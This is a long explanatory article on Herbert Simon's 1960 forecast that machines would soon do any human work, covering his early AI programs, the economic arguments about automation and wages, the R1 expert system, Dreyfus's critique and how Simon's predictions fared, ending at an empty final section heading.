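# Herbert Simon's forecast that machines would do any human work within twenty years

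## What did Simon predict, and when?

Herbert Simon (1916–2001) was an American social scientist and one of the founders of artificial intelligence (AI). In 1960 he wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a human could do. Most writers who quote this forecast misdate it to 1965. It is one of the earliest predictions of when AI would match people, or come close, across the whole range of intellectual work. It is also one of the most quoted, usually as an example of how badly experts can misjudge their own field.

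Simon came to computers from the study of organisations. He took a doctorate in political science at the University of Chicago in 1943, and his dissertation grew into *Administrative Behavior* (1947), a book about how people in organisations make decisions. He argued that nobody can list every option and trace every consequence, so people use procedures that usually lead to something good enough. He later called this "bounded rationality". From 1949 until his death he taught at the Carnegie Institute of Technology in Pittsburgh, which became Carnegie Mellon University in 1967. He shared computing's Turing Award with his collaborator Allen Newell in 1975 and won the Nobel prize in economics in 1978.

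### The programs behind the forecast

Simon met Newell at the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California where Newell worked and Simon was a consultant. With Cliff Shaw, a RAND programmer, they created the Logic Theorist in 1955 and 1956. Some historians regard it as the first AI program. It was designed to prove theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell tried to derive mathematics from logic. The program started from the theorem and worked backwards, using only a few kinds of step. A computer could in principle reach the theorem by writing out every valid chain of steps from the axioms, but the number of chains multiplies with each step, so the search would soon become hopeless.

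The program tried substitution first, looking for an axiom or an earlier theorem that would turn into the target once it replaced the letters with new expressions. Theorem 2.01 of *Principia*, for example, is "if p implies not-p, then not-p". One of the axioms is "if p or p, then p". Replacing p with not-p gives "if not-p or not-p, then not-p". *Principia* defines "p implies q" as "not-p or q", so "not-p or not-p" is another way of writing "p implies not-p", and the theorem follows.

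When substitution failed, the program replaced the problem with an easier one. To prove q, it could look for a known theorem "p implies q" and then try to prove p. To prove "p implies r", it could find a known theorem "p implies q" and then try to prove "q implies r". The program applied the same methods to each new problem, so the search branched like a tree. To limit the search, the version that Newell and Simon published in 1956 took up no new subproblems once it had made more than fifty attempts at substitution. The methods were heuristics, or rules of thumb for looking in likely places, and did not guarantee a proof. They were much like the procedures that Simon had described in office workers.

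Simon first ran the program by having his wife, his children and some graduate students each play one component. In January 1956 he told a class that he and Newell had "invented a thinking machine" over Christmas. Edward Feigenbaum, one of the students, remembered that everybody looked blank. The program produced its first proof on a computer, RAND's JOHNNIAC, that August. It went on to prove 38 of the first 52 theorems in chapter two of *Principia*. Its proof of theorem 2.85 was shorter and more direct than the one in the book, and Russell was delighted when Simon showed it to him.

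To reach that score, the program could use all the earlier theorems in each proof, including those it had failed to prove. One of the 52, theorem 2.13, was beyond its methods, as its makers explained. Newell and Simon had hoped for more, reporting in May 1956 that, judging by the hand simulations, the program would prove the chapter's theorems. In *Executable Archaeology* (2026), Moews and Shrager reconstructed two versions of the program from the published code, and their results support the original score. The 1956 version proved 40 of the 52 after repairs, including one that stopped it from looping forever on certain substitutions. A teaching version from 1963 proved 33, plus two more by doubtful steps.

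Newell, Shaw and Simon next studied how people prove theorems, and they used what they learned in a more ambitious program, the General Problem Solver. It used "means-ends analysis", in which the program compared the present situation with the goal, picked out a difference between them and looked for an action that would reduce it. If something blocked the action, clearing the obstacle became a new goal. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The largest disc is on the wrong peg, so the program should move it. Smaller discs are in the way, so it must first move those, and so on down to a disc that is free.

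The program got its name because its makers kept the method of solving problems separate from the facts about any one problem. In principle, the same program could work on both logic and puzzles. It also seemed to have uses in business. In *Will the computer outwit man?*, a *Fortune* article, Burck (1964) described how Geoffrey Clarkson of MIT used it to imitate an investment officer at a trust. Clarkson's program predicted which shares the officer would buy, and how many of each, with what Burck called "astonishing accuracy".

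Logic exercises and share portfolios are a small part of the work people do, but Simon's view of people led him to forecast that machines would do all of it. He and Newell took their programs to be models of human thought. They held that a human being is exactly as determinate as a computer, with genes supplying the first program and experience the rest. Simon told *Fortune*'s readers that intelligent human behaviour was the product of "a complex but finite and determinate set of laws". If that is right, and if two programs written within a few years had already captured some of those laws, then finding the rest would seem to require only more work of the same kind.

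The last step is the doubtful one, and people in the field could see that at the time. Burck put Newell and Simon under the heading "the optimistic extremists", and reported that researchers had made relatively little progress in getting a machine to form concepts and generalise as people do. In 1957 Simon had predicted, among other things, that a computer would win the world chess championship within ten years, and with three years left he still stood by the prediction.

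### The sentence and its printings

Simon made the forecast in *The New Science of Management Decision* (1960), a 50-page book about how computers would change business decision-making. It was the third volume of the Ford Distinguished Lectures, and it reads like a lecture. Shortly before the forecast, Simon mentions some "armchair analysis" of future occupations that he has no time to go through in detail.

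Luke Muehlhauser (2016), who traced many early AI forecasts to their original sources for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, quotes the full paragraph containing the forecast. Simon wrote that, technologically, machines would become "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". He added that he had argued for this earlier in the lectures.

Most quotations leave out the word "technologically", which limits Simon's claim to what machines could do, whatever the cost. He was not predicting that machines would actually be doing all the work by 1980. In the next sentence, he turns to economics and the jobs in which he thought people would keep a comparative advantage (those at which they would be relatively best, even if machines could do them too).

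Five years later, Simon (1965) reprinted the lectures in *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management*, together with an essay on the long-range economic effects of automation and another on whether machines would manage the corporation. The book is 111 pages long, and the lectures make up roughly half of it. A library catalogue's summary of the book follows the same order, starting with long-term economics and ending with the subjects of the lectures, including heuristic problem solving and the future organisation of business. One reading list, *Herbert Simon, 1916–2001*, treats *The New Science of Management Decision* and *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* as two names for a single work. The bibliography *Herbert Alexander Simon* records a revised edition under the older title from 1977.

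Later writers generally cite page 96 of the 1965 book, which is in the reprinted lectures. They also tend to drop the word "that" and quote the phrase as "any work a man can do", which doesn't change the meaning.

The deadline depends on which date "within twenty years" is counted from. Simon made the estimate in 1960, so 1980 is the fairer deadline. But readers who first saw the sentence in the 1965 book had good reason to count to 1985, and Simon in effect gave himself five more years by reprinting it with the number unchanged.

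The five-year difference hardly affects whether Simon was right, but it matters more for understanding why he was so confident. In 1960 the first machine proof was only four years old, and the General Problem Solver was newer still. He was extrapolating from a very short run of successes and had not yet seen the next five years of research.

### The other forecasts of 1960

Simon made two more forecasts of this kind the same year in a different text, a volume of essays that looked ahead to 1985 and marked the tenth anniversary of Carnegie's business school. Langlois (2002) recounts in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work* that the editors challenged Simon to answer the question "The Corporation: Will It Be Managed by Machines?"

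Simon wrote that in much less than twenty-five years machines would be technically able to replace people in "any and all human functions in organizations". He expected machines to duplicate the brain's powers of solving problems and handling information within about a decade.

| Text | What machines would be able to do | Time allowed | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The New Science of Management Decision* (1960) | Any work a person can do | Twenty years | 1980 |
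| The same sentence in *The Shape of Automation* (1965) | Any work a person can do | Twenty years | 1985, if counted from the reprint |
| "The Corporation: Will It Be Managed by Machines?" (1960) | All human functions in organisations | Much less than twenty-five years | Well before 1985 |
| "The Corporation: Will It Be Managed by Machines?" (1960) | The brain's problem solving and information handling | About a decade | About 1970 |

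The two texts are easy to confuse, especially because the 1965 book contains both. "Much less than twenty-five years" and "within twenty years" point to about the same date, which suggests that the figure in the lectures was Simon's settled opinion and not a round number chosen for an audience. The ten-year forecast is the boldest. It leaves out the work of hands, eyes and legs, but it covers nearly everything that people now mean by human-level AI, and its deadline was around 1970.

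### The argument over automation

Simon wrote these forecasts mainly for managers and business scholars. By the time the 1965 book came out, Americans were publicly debating whether automation would take their jobs, and a claim that machines could soon do any work was bound to sound like part of that debate.

The best-known warning came from the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964), whose members included the chemist Linus Pauling and the economist Gunnar Myrdal. In March of that year, the committee sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum about three upheavals, in weapons, in human rights and in what it called "cybernation", the combination of computers with self-regulating machines. Cybernation worried the committee most because it would allow almost unlimited output with less and less human labour, while most people could get a share of that output only by holding a job.

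The committee reported that output per hour of work had grown by more than 3.5% a year from 1961 to 1963, faster than the historical average. It also reported that official unemployment had been at least 5.5% throughout the decade so far, and was about 15% among teenagers and 30% among Black teenagers. It estimated that over eight million people wanted work and had none, twice the official number, if those who had given up looking were counted. A durable machine, it said, might already cost as little as a third of the yearly wages of the worker it replaced. These figures show that many people lacked work, but not that computers were the reason. The committee itself also blamed weak demand, though it traced that weakness back to cybernation.

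The White House replied politely within weeks, pointing out that Johnson had already asked Congress for a commission on technological change. Burck dismissed the committee as one of several "offbeat groups" and saw the computer as the invention that would keep the American economy growing. According to The Wilson Quarterly's *Automation Anxiety* (2013), commentators at mid-century mostly thought of automation as a problem of abundance, painful for some workers but manageable.

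Simon's predictions of what machines would soon be able to do went at least as far as the committee's, but he did not share its fear of mass unemployment. The economist Robert Heilbroner, who reviewed Simon's *The Shape of Automation* in March 1966, argued that automation did threaten lasting unemployment or a glut of goods. Simon answered in a letter to The New York Review of Books. He agreed that the whole point of automation was to let fewer people produce more, and that it had pushed workers out of farming and manufacturing, but said that on balance it had not pushed them out of the labour market.

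## What work did Simon expect people to keep?

Simon called himself a technological radical and an economic conservative. The sociologist Daniel Bell explained the labels in The New York Review of Books in November 1965, while recommending *The Shape of Automation*. Simon believed computers would make revolutionary advances in solving problems and making decisions, but he expected the economy to absorb them without great disruption.

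Earlier in the paragraph where he claims that machines will be capable of any work, Simon says that comparative advantage will decide who does it. Machines will take the tasks in which their lead over people is greatest, and people will keep those in which it is smallest. A short RAND paper, *What have computers to do with management?* (1959), had already argued that as programmers solved the technical problems, the choice between man and computer would depend less on feasibility and more on economics.

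### Bookkeepers and stenographers

The principle of comparative advantage goes back to the economist David Ricardo. Langlois illustrates it with two people in an office, one of whom is better at both management and secretarial work. The office may still get more done if the weaker one does all the secretarial work, because it loses an hour of good management for every hour the stronger one spends typing.

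Simon applied the same reasoning to machines. Suppose computers are a thousand times faster at arithmetic than bookkeepers, but only a hundred times faster at taking dictation than stenographers (clerks who write down speech in shorthand). Simon expected the number of bookkeepers per thousand employees to fall in that case, and the number of stenographers to rise.

For example, a firm might need 1,000 hours of bookkeeping and 100 hours of dictation a week, and have one hour of computer time, which is enough for either job. Using the computer for bookkeeping leaves the staff with 100 hours of work, while using it for dictation leaves them with 1,000. The firm therefore saves 900 more hours of labour by giving the computer the bookkeeping, even though the computer is far better than people at both jobs. Stenographers' share of the human work then rises from one-eleventh to all of it.

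The example shows why stenographers become a larger share of the staff. Whether the firm employs more of them in total depends on demand, as Bell pointed out. If cheaper bookkeeping lets the firm grow, it will have more letters to dictate. Otherwise, the bookkeepers must look for work elsewhere.

Simon thought the rule also applied to executives. If computers were a hundred times faster than executives at making investment decisions but only ten times faster at handling employees' grievances, with equally good results, computers would make the investment decisions and executives would handle the grievances.

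All this depends on computer time being scarce. With a second hour of it, the firm in the example could automate the dictation too, depending on the price. If a machine-hour costs $50 and does 100 stenographer-hours of work, the firm has no reason to pay a human stenographer more than 50 cents an hour, or a bookkeeper more than 5 cents. People are therefore right to choose dictation, and they may never run out of it. But comparative advantage doesn't guarantee them a living wage, and 50 cents an hour may be too little to live on.

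Zhu (2026) derives a ceiling of this kind for AI agents, the "Compute-Anchored Wage". Zhu argues that agents are a technology for turning computing equipment into labour, so where people and agents can replace each other, the cost of computing limits what people can earn. On this argument, wages for mental work need not fall to zero, even though anyone can copy an agent almost for free.

The ceiling could still be high. Noahpinion's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, a post on an economics blog, argues that people will keep good jobs if something limits the amount of AI without also limiting people. This could be a shortage of computing power or a legal restriction on the land and energy that data centres may use. Machine-hours would then be expensive, and businesses would save them for the most valuable work. Without such a limit, data centres could take the land and energy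 that people need.

### Simon's case for rising wages

Simon made a separate argument about wages in the first chapter of the 1965 book. Digitopoly's *An old result on automation and wages* (2019) reconstructs it. The chapter begins with horses, whose numbers depended on the market, so their population shrank when engines took over their work. Gray (1970), in a hostile review for the student newspaper The Michigan Daily, repeats the book's figures of 21 million horses in 1915 and 2 million by 1960. The supply of human workers does not adjust in this way, so Simon took the number of workers as fixed and asked what new technology would do to their pay.

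He imagined an economy with a single good, which people can either consume or save and use as capital. Producing one unit takes *a* hours of labour and *b* units of capital. If the wage is *w*, the interest rate is *r* and the good's price is 1, competition makes the cost of a unit equal to its price:

w × a + (1 + r) × b = 1

Suppose making one unit of output takes 0.3 hours of labour and 0.5 units of capital, and the interest rate is 10%. Capital costs 0.55 units including interest, which leaves 0.45 for labour, so the wage is 1.5 units an hour. If an invention cuts the labour needed to 0.25 hours, the wage rises to 1.8. If it cuts the capital needed to 0.4 units instead, the wage rises to about 1.87. Workers receive the whole gain in both cases, because savers will supply as much capital as producers want at 10%, while the number of workers cannot grow.

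Simon allowed one exception. An invention might save a lot of labour but need much more capital, say 0.1 hours of labour and 0.7 units of capital for each unit of output. At the old wage and interest rate, this method costs only 0.92 a unit, so producers will want to switch to it. If savers cannot supply the extra capital at 10%, the interest rate will rise. When it reaches 25%, the wage will have fallen to 1.25.

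Simon's result was so little known that Francesco Caselli and Alan Manning published a more general version in 2019 without having heard of his. In their model, average wages rise as long as capital goods become cheaper relative to consumer goods. The economist Benjamin Moll commented under the Digitopoly post that he, Lukasz Rachel and Pascual Restrepo were working on a model in which the result fails because capital is harder to supply. This is close to the exception Simon had allowed.

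Simon's proof faces a more serious difficulty if machines can do everything. Each of the methods above uses some labour. A machine that can do any work allows a method that uses none, so *a* is zero and the wage drops out of the equation. The proof works for tools that make workers more productive, but Simon was forecasting machines that would need no workers.

### The dispute with Heilbroner

In his 1966 review, Heilbroner challenged Simon's optimism by questioning future demand. Simon expected the average family to earn $28,000 a year, in 1966 dollars, soon after the turn of the century. In a passage quoted by The Wilson Quarterly, Heilbroner extended the same 3% growth to reach $56,000 by 2025 and $112,000 by 2045. He thought that, unless the economy was to become "a collective vomitorium", people would run out of things to want long before then.

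Simon replied in May that he had great respect for people's ability to think up reasonable ways of spending $112,000, "given a little advance warning". He pointed out that unemployment was below 4% and falling after half a century of rapid technological advance, so economic institutions, not technology, must determine how many people have work. He thought the world's economic problems, for his generation and the next, were problems of scarcity. He made a similar complaint in *The Automation Bogy*, an article for the magazine Dissent, listing Heilbroner among the "criers of alarm" who were distracting liberals from more important causes.

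Simon was right about spending, as The Wilson Quarterly observes, although his income figures were off. But Heilbroner had a better argument, which he restated beside Simon's letter in The New York Review of Books. Workers who left farms and factories had found jobs in services because richer customers wanted more services and machines had been slow to enter that part of the economy. Heilbroner believed that machines were about to enter it. If they displaced people there too, he saw only public jobs, shorter hours and earlier retirement as remedies. He did not expect a ceiling on consumption for another 50 to 75 years.

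Simon's unemployment figures don't settle this, because they came from a period when machines could do very little office or service work. The same is true of a government survey that Bell cited against the alarmists. It covered ten federal agencies, with 1,325,000 affected employees, that had introduced data-processing machines. Over three years the machines displaced only 1,600 people, of whom 2% (about thirty) lost their jobs. But Simon was forecasting that machines would soon be able to do everything those employees did. Heilbroner's premise about services was a milder version of that forecast, so Simon could not dismiss it as a fantasy about technology. He had to rely on the market to find people new work at decent pay, but comparative advantage implies only that they could find work, not that it would pay decently.

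### What economists now conclude about wages

Simon's wage proof leaves out the case in which computers can do all economically valuable work, which several economists have since studied. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, assumes that they can, including physical work through the machinery they control. Like Simon, he distinguishes what is feasible from what is worth doing. Every task takes some computing power, and in the long run people earn at most the value of the computing power that their work saves. A stenographer who saves a hundredth of a machine-hour earns at most a hundredth of the price of a machine-hour. That price stays above zero because computing power always has other uses. But as the stock of computers grows without limit, output grows with it while wages remain capped, so labour's share of national income approaches zero.

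Restrepo nevertheless concludes that workers as a group would earn more than they did before AI. If some of them moved to a zone without AI and worked as they used to, they would produce at least as much as they did before. In an economy that already uses everyone efficiently, this move cannot raise total output, so those workers must already have been contributing at least that much where they were, and a competitive market pays them for it. The argument assumes that human skill and computing power are the only scarce inputs. If workers in the zone also need land or energy, they must compete with the machines for it, and the proof fails. Restrepo expects the damage to be limited, partly because AI would help expand the supply of such inputs.

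Even in this model, particular groups can lose badly. If a lack of good software holds automation back while computing power is plentiful, people whose skills are still needed can earn a large premium. They lose it as soon as software takes over the last of their tasks.

Restrepo also qualifies Simon's rule about who does what. Some work, such as producing food and energy, is a "bottleneck", meaning that the economy cannot keep growing unless this work expands too. If only people did one of these jobs, its output would stay fixed and limit growth. Machines therefore end up doing at least part of every kind of bottleneck work, even where their advantage over people is small. People may keep some of the other work, such as hospitality or the arts. In Fortune's (2026) summary, most of what people do for a living isn't important enough to bother replacing. These jobs would not let people share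 in the growth, because firms would automate them if the pay rose above the cost of doing so.

Korinek and Suh (2024) are gloomier in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*. If there are always enough tasks too complex for machines, wages may rise forever. If human tasks have a maximum complexity and machines reach it, wages collapse. Simon's phrase "any work that a man can do" describes the second case. The two results are partly compatible, because Restrepo compares the final level of wages with a world that never had AI. Wages could climb well above their final level while automation is incomplete, then fall steeply at the end. On either account, Simon could not count on wages rising steadily once machines were as capable as he predicted.

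### The jobs on Simon's list

In the lecture, Simon expected people to keep jobs that involve dealing flexibly with rough surroundings. According to the passage that Muehlhauser quotes, these included some manual work, operating machines such as earth-movers, some kinds of problem solving that follow no set procedure, and services that depend on meeting face to face. People would spend less time on an organisation's daily work and more on maintaining the system that did it. His companion essay on the corporation gave a longer list, which Langlois summarises:

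- workers who fill the gaps in an automated process, doing small jobs for eye, hand and brain that are not worth automating
- maintenance workers, including those who prevent breakdowns
- managers, who would do less supervising and more planning, and would deal with whatever was not routine
- designers of products and processes and, at the top, of organisations
- people in personal services ("perhaps more of us will be salesmen").

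Nearly all of these jobs involve surprises. Simon thought people could deal with an unpredictable environment either by making the machine flexible or by simplifying the environment. Langlois gives the example of the American West, which early explorers crossed on foot, adapting to the ground as they went. Railway companies instead laid tracks, so that a fast but inflexible locomotive could cross without adapting. Simplifying the environment is usually cheaper, so machines spread wherever someone can do it. Banks succeeded with cash machines, but the automat, a self-service restaurant, failed to displace waiters.

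Simon wrote that people's greatest remaining advantages were a brain that could turn to any problem, flexible senses and hands, and legs that could cross rough ground. He thought the brain would be the easiest to duplicate, and expected that to take about ten years. "We are much further from replacing the eyes, the hands, and the legs", he added. He was right about the order, and robots in 2026 still lag behind software that does purely mental work.

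In 2002, Langlois judged that the predictions in the companion essay "hold up remarkably well", perhaps unlike Simon's better-known ones about AI. Machines had taken over routine and well-defined tasks, and people had moved into maintenance, design, management and services. This describes the labour market fairly but hardly tests Simon's reasoning. In 2002 machines could not do most of the jobs on his list at any price. People kept those jobs because they had an absolute advantage in them, and anyone who expected computers to remain clumsy and follow instructions literally would have predicted the same. Langlois, writing two decades before general-purpose chatbots, thought the limits of AI were irrelevant because it would go on making economic sense to build narrow machines and simplify their surroundings.

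### Did Simon mean human-level AI?

Muehlhauser uses the same passage to question the usual reading of the forecast. He argues that, in context, it isn't so clear that Simon meant human-level AI or something like it, because Simon thought people would keep a comparative advantage in many areas.

Simon's expectation that people would keep some jobs doesn't imply that he thought machines would be unable to do them, because a person can have a comparative advantage over a machine that is better at everything. In his own example, stenographers keep their jobs although computers take dictation a hundred times faster, and executives hear grievances although computers would handle them ten times faster and just as well. The companion essay's ten-year forecast for the brain also makes it hard to believe that he meant something modest.

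The remark about eyes, hands and legs gives Muehlhauser's doubt better support. If thinking would take ten years and the rest of the body was "much further" off, then twenty years was a short time for machines to become capable of "any work that a man can do", which includes laying bricks and nursing the sick. Simon may have assumed that engineers would simplify the surroundings, as they had with the railways, but a locomotive that needs tracks can't do everything a person on foot can do. The doubt affects only definitions of human-level AI that include physical work, because Simon meant what he wrote about intellectual work.

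## Why did the forecast fail, and how far has it since come true?

In January 1980, the year of Simon's deadline, the Digital Equipment Corporation began regular use of R1, a program that did one part of one office job, working out how to put together the company's VAX-11 computers. R1 came from Simon's university and was the first commercially successful "expert system", a program that applies rules drawn from human specialists.

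### R1 at Digital

Digital let its customers choose from about 420 components, so most orders were one of a kind. Employees called technical editors checked each order for missing or incompatible parts and prepared instructions for assembling the machine. Digital had tried and failed several times to write a conventional program for this work.

R1 consisted of if-then rules. Its creator, McDermott (1981), translates one into English in *The Formative Years*: if R1 is placing a module for connecting terminals, and a suitable rack has enough free slots, then it should check for panel space. At each step R1 found the rules that matched the situation and applied one. It ended by printing diagrams of how the 90 or so parts of a typical system fitted together.

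The first version had about 250 rules and could handle simple orders. McDermott guessed that it had half the knowledge it needed, but five months later it had about 750 rules, most of the new ones for special situations. In a test on 50 recent orders it made 12 mistakes, nearly all in details finer than those the human editors worked out. Regular use was harder, and between May and December 1980 staff filed problem reports on about 40% of orders, although some of the reports were mistaken. By the time Polit described the program from inside Digital in *R1 And Beyond* (1984), it had 2,500 rules and configured every VAX-11 the company made in the United States, along with some other machines.

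The program saved many times what it cost. Time's *Putting Knowledge to Work* gave the saving as $25 million a year, and a textbook that Muehlhauser quotes estimated it at $40 million a year by 1986.

R1 could do no other work because it relied entirely on those rules, and people had to write every one. Early versions placed a computer's cabinets in a straight row, regardless of the size of the customer's room. Two researchers needed about three months and another 100 rules to make R1 fit the cabinets into a real room. Digital needed a separate program to help salespeople choose the components in the first place. Because R1 could not learn about new products by itself, Digital also had to train staff to keep it up to date.

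### Why general ability did not follow

Simon's programs of the 1950s solved problems by searching through possibilities, and the number of possibilities grows exponentially with the size of the problem. He used chess to explain this to Stewart (1994), in *Omni Interview*. A player has perhaps 20 possible moves and the opponent 20 replies, which makes 400 positions, and the player's next move makes 8,000. After ten moves, five by each side, there are about 10 trillion positions. A computer that examines a million positions a second would need four months to examine them all. Looking two moves further ahead would take 130 years, and a computer twenty times as fast could look only one move further in the same time.

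Simon knew that a program often can't try every combination of steps, and he proposed using heuristics to narrow the search. But a heuristic that works well for one problem seldom helps with another, so people have to find new ones for each kind of work. Assembling a VAX-11 computer typically took 1,000 steps, with about three possible paths at each. A program that tried every combination would face 3¹⁰⁰⁰ of them, a number with 478 digits. R1, the program that planned the assembly, needed very little search because people had supplied it with rules that picked out the right path at each step.

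Digital's experts found it surprisingly hard to state the rules they followed, and often could do so only after they had seen R1 break them. For two parts of the job, they swore that they had told McDermott everything relevant, but they had not. This was a narrow technical task with printed manuals, and everyday life has no such manuals. Langlois borrows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's example of going to the refrigerator to make a midnight snack. A person doing this ignores almost everything that is logically possible but irrelevant. A program without a person's background knowledge must either get it from a programmer or work out what to ignore, which can be a huge task in itself. Philosophers and AI researchers call this difficulty the "frame problem".

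The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky suggested storing knowledge in sets of expectations, which he called frames. For example, a person who enters a room expects to find a desk or a chair. Frames helped programs find information faster, but people still had to fill them in.

Difficulties with perception and movement held back the automation of physical work. *Computer Intelligence* (Staples, 1983) reports a talk to Carnegie Mellon's business club in which Simon said that noticing or counting people in a room was still at or beyond the frontier of robotics. Robots also needed hands that could pick up an egg without breaking it. People see and grasp things so easily that they can miss how much computation it takes. In their part of *The Implications of Kasparov Vs. Deep Blue* (Seirawan, Simon and Munakata, 1997), Simon and the computer scientist Toshinori Munakata thought that recognising patterns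 in sights and sounds was perhaps the most demanding computation the human brain does. Simon had expected eyes, hands and legs to be harder to replace than the brain, so this obstacle should have surprised him less than the others.

These difficulties were easy to underestimate because they didn't arise in the early programs. Logic puzzles and simple games are small enough to search, and their rules fit on a page. In a 1957 talk, quoted in a 2020 post on the blog Conversable Economist, Simon cited programs that could tell the letter O from the letter A, play a fair game of checkers and design small electric motors. He warned that successful examples were "still very few", but he took them as the beginning of a steady advance towards everything the human mind can do.

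Other researchers reasoned in the same way. According to a history that Muehlhauser quotes, the first generation believed that great chess playing rested on principles common to all intelligent behaviour, so understanding chess would mean understanding the rest. Unless that is true, a program that plays a little chess is a first step only towards better chess, not towards general intelligence. The computer scientist Danny Hillis recalled that MIT's AI laboratory was in "explosive growth" in 1974, but that a few years later researchers had invented many powerful methods that did not seem to work on larger problems.

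### Dreyfus's critique

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who taught at MIT, had objected to this reasoning in a RAND paper the same year that Simon reprinted his forecast. Dreyfus (1965), in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, argued that researchers had combined some early successes with a belief that intelligent activities differ only in how complex they are. It seemed to follow that they could program any of them. Dreyfus thought that some activities differed in kind, because they depended on three human abilities that the programs left out:

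- "fringe consciousness", or background awareness of things outside one's attention, as when a chess player senses which part of the board matters before analysing any moves
- telling what is essential to a problem from what is accidental
- tolerating ambiguity, as people do when they understand a sentence whose words have several meanings.

Dreyfus sorted intelligent activities into four types and argued that programmers could handle only the two that did not require these abilities. He thought progress on the other two would have to wait for computers "of an entirely different sort", of which the brain was the only existing example. According to *Dreyfus on the "Fringe"*, an article in the journal AI & Society, he advised researchers in the meantime to aim for a partnership in which computers processed symbols in formal problems and people did the rest.

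Simon rejected the claim that intuition was beyond programs. He thought intuition was simply recognition, and he had experiments to support this. He and his colleague Bill Chase showed chess players a position from a real game for five seconds and asked them to rebuild it. Grandmasters placed about 24 or 25 pieces correctly, and weekend players six or seven. When the same pieces were arranged at random, the grandmasters did hardly better than the weekend players. The grandmasters had been remembering familiar patterns rather than individual pieces. Simon also described to Stewart a small program that found the important squares on a board by starting with a large central piece and moving on to pieces it attacked or defended.

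The chess experiment is good evidence that intuition draws on a large store of learned patterns, and it makes fringe consciousness less mysterious than Dreyfus supposed. But it doesn't show that programmers could write those patterns down within twenty years, as Simon's forecast required. Dreyfus was right about that, since the programs of 1980 still had trouble with context, relevance and ambiguity, and their makers had found no general solution.

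Dreyfus also went too far. Papert, an AI researcher at MIT, mocked him in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968) for arguing that a computer could not move a mechanical arm fast enough to play ping-pong, and attacked his explanation of why machines could play checkers but not chess. Dreyfus soon lost to a chess program by Richard Greenblatt of MIT, although he protested that he had never said computers would always play badly.

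Dreyfus's more important mistake was to conclude that digital computers could not cope with ambiguous language. The AI systems of 2026 run on digital computers and handle it well. He was right to doubt that people could program such abilities by hand, since the makers of these systems train them on vast numbers of examples instead of writing out rules. Simon moved some way towards that view in 1997, when he and Munakata wrote that "human programming cannot do the job" of acquiring new patterns, and that machines would have to learn them for themselves.

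### The ten-year predictions of 1957

In a 1957 talk, written with Newell and published in the journal Operations Research in 1958, Simon made four predictions for the next ten years. They are easier to judge than the twenty-year forecast because each is about a particular achievement. Sullivan (1997), in a mailing list post titled *Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions*, quotes them in full and compares them with events up to 1997.

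| By 1967, according to Simon and Newell | What happened | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A computer would be world chess champion, unless the rules barred it | IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in May 1997 | Thirty years late |
| A computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem | A program settled the Robbins problem in 1996 | At least 29 years late |
| A computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value | Several musicians told Simon that they found computer pieces interesting | Unproven |
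| Most psychological theories would be programs, or statements about what programs are like | Computer models became influential | Missed |

Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov 3½ to 2½ in a six-game match in 1997. The match was not an official world championship, but Kasparov was the highest-rated player in the world, so it is reasonable to count the chess prediction as fulfilled that year.

Whether the theorem prediction has come true depends on what "discover" means. In the 1930s, Herbert Robbins asked whether a certain set of equations defines ordinary Boolean algebra, a problem that some leading mathematicians tried and failed to solve. Software from the Argonne National Laboratory found the proof. As Sullivan notes, the software did not originate the theorem, so a strict judge would not count even this as a success.

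### Simon's defence

Simon thought his predictions had done much better. When Stewart asked him in 1994 about the rosy predictions of AI researchers, he answered that three of his four had come true within ten years, all but the one about chess, though people could "quibble" about the word "most" in the one about psychology. In a 1998 e-mail exchange (Rapaport and Simon, *citation needed for your prediction about chess*), he called the four predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said that in the same position he would make them again, for the same reasons.

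Simon remembered the predictions as easier than they were. In the interview he recalled saying that a computer would prove "a significant mathematical theorem", but in the published version the theorem had to be new and the computer had to discover it. He also recalled predicting music "of aesthetic interest", and as proof he described playing recordings to several professional musicians without telling them what they were hearing. But the 1957 talk mentions that a computer at the University of Illinois was composing music and that a competent judge had found the results aesthetically interesting, so by Simon's later test the prediction had come true before he made it.

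On chess, Simon admitted to being wrong "by a factor of four". He now expected a computer to need 40 years instead of ten, which turned out to be exactly right. He explained that he had expected a huge increase in work on computer chess, which never came. More researchers would surely have helped, but they could not have supplied the hardware. Simon told an audience that included Staples that the best programs of 1983 looked at up to a million possibilities before a move. Deep Blue examined about 18 billion positions in three minutes. Simon and Munakata gave much of the credit for its victory to improved chess knowledge, because doubling its speed in the year before the match had let it look only a fraction of a move further ahead. Even so, no chess program of 1967 had anything like Deep Blue's computing power.

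In a footnote, Langlois summarises the interview as Simon's claim that all his predictions had come true except the one about chess. This is broader than what Simon said. He was defending the four predictions of 1957, and neither he nor Stewart mentioned the forecast that machines would do any work within twenty years.

Simon's own remarks from around the deadline show that the forecast had plainly failed. In the 1983 talk he said that there were "no discernible limits" to what people could program computers to do, but he no longer gave a date. He thought publicity had oversold robotics a little, at least for the short run. He said one of the big lessons of AI's first 27 years was that a college professor is much easier to automate than a bulldozer operator. In 1960 he had expected operators of earth-moving equipment to keep their jobs for economic reasons, but now he was describing a technical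 obstacle.

Nobody had automated a professor's job by 1983. That year Simon described Caduceus, a program for diagnosing internal diseases that he thought good enough for a doctor to consult on a difficult case, and Bacon, a program that looked for laws in data. If two quantities rose together, Bacon tried dividing one by the other, and if one rose as the other fell, it tried multiplying them. Given the planets' distances from the sun and the times they take to orbit it, Bacon found Kepler's third law, that the square of the time divided by the cube of the distance is the same for every planet. This took Bacon about 59 seconds, while Kepler had taken ten years. But Bacon's makers had chosen the data, and deciding what to measure is a large part of a scientist's work.

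In 1997, after Deep Blue's victory, Simon and Munakata wrote that computers performed like highly expert humans in areas such as chess but were "still far behind people" in complex everyday environments. Even the later deadline for his forecast, 1985, had passed twelve years earlier.

### The forecast against the machines of 2026

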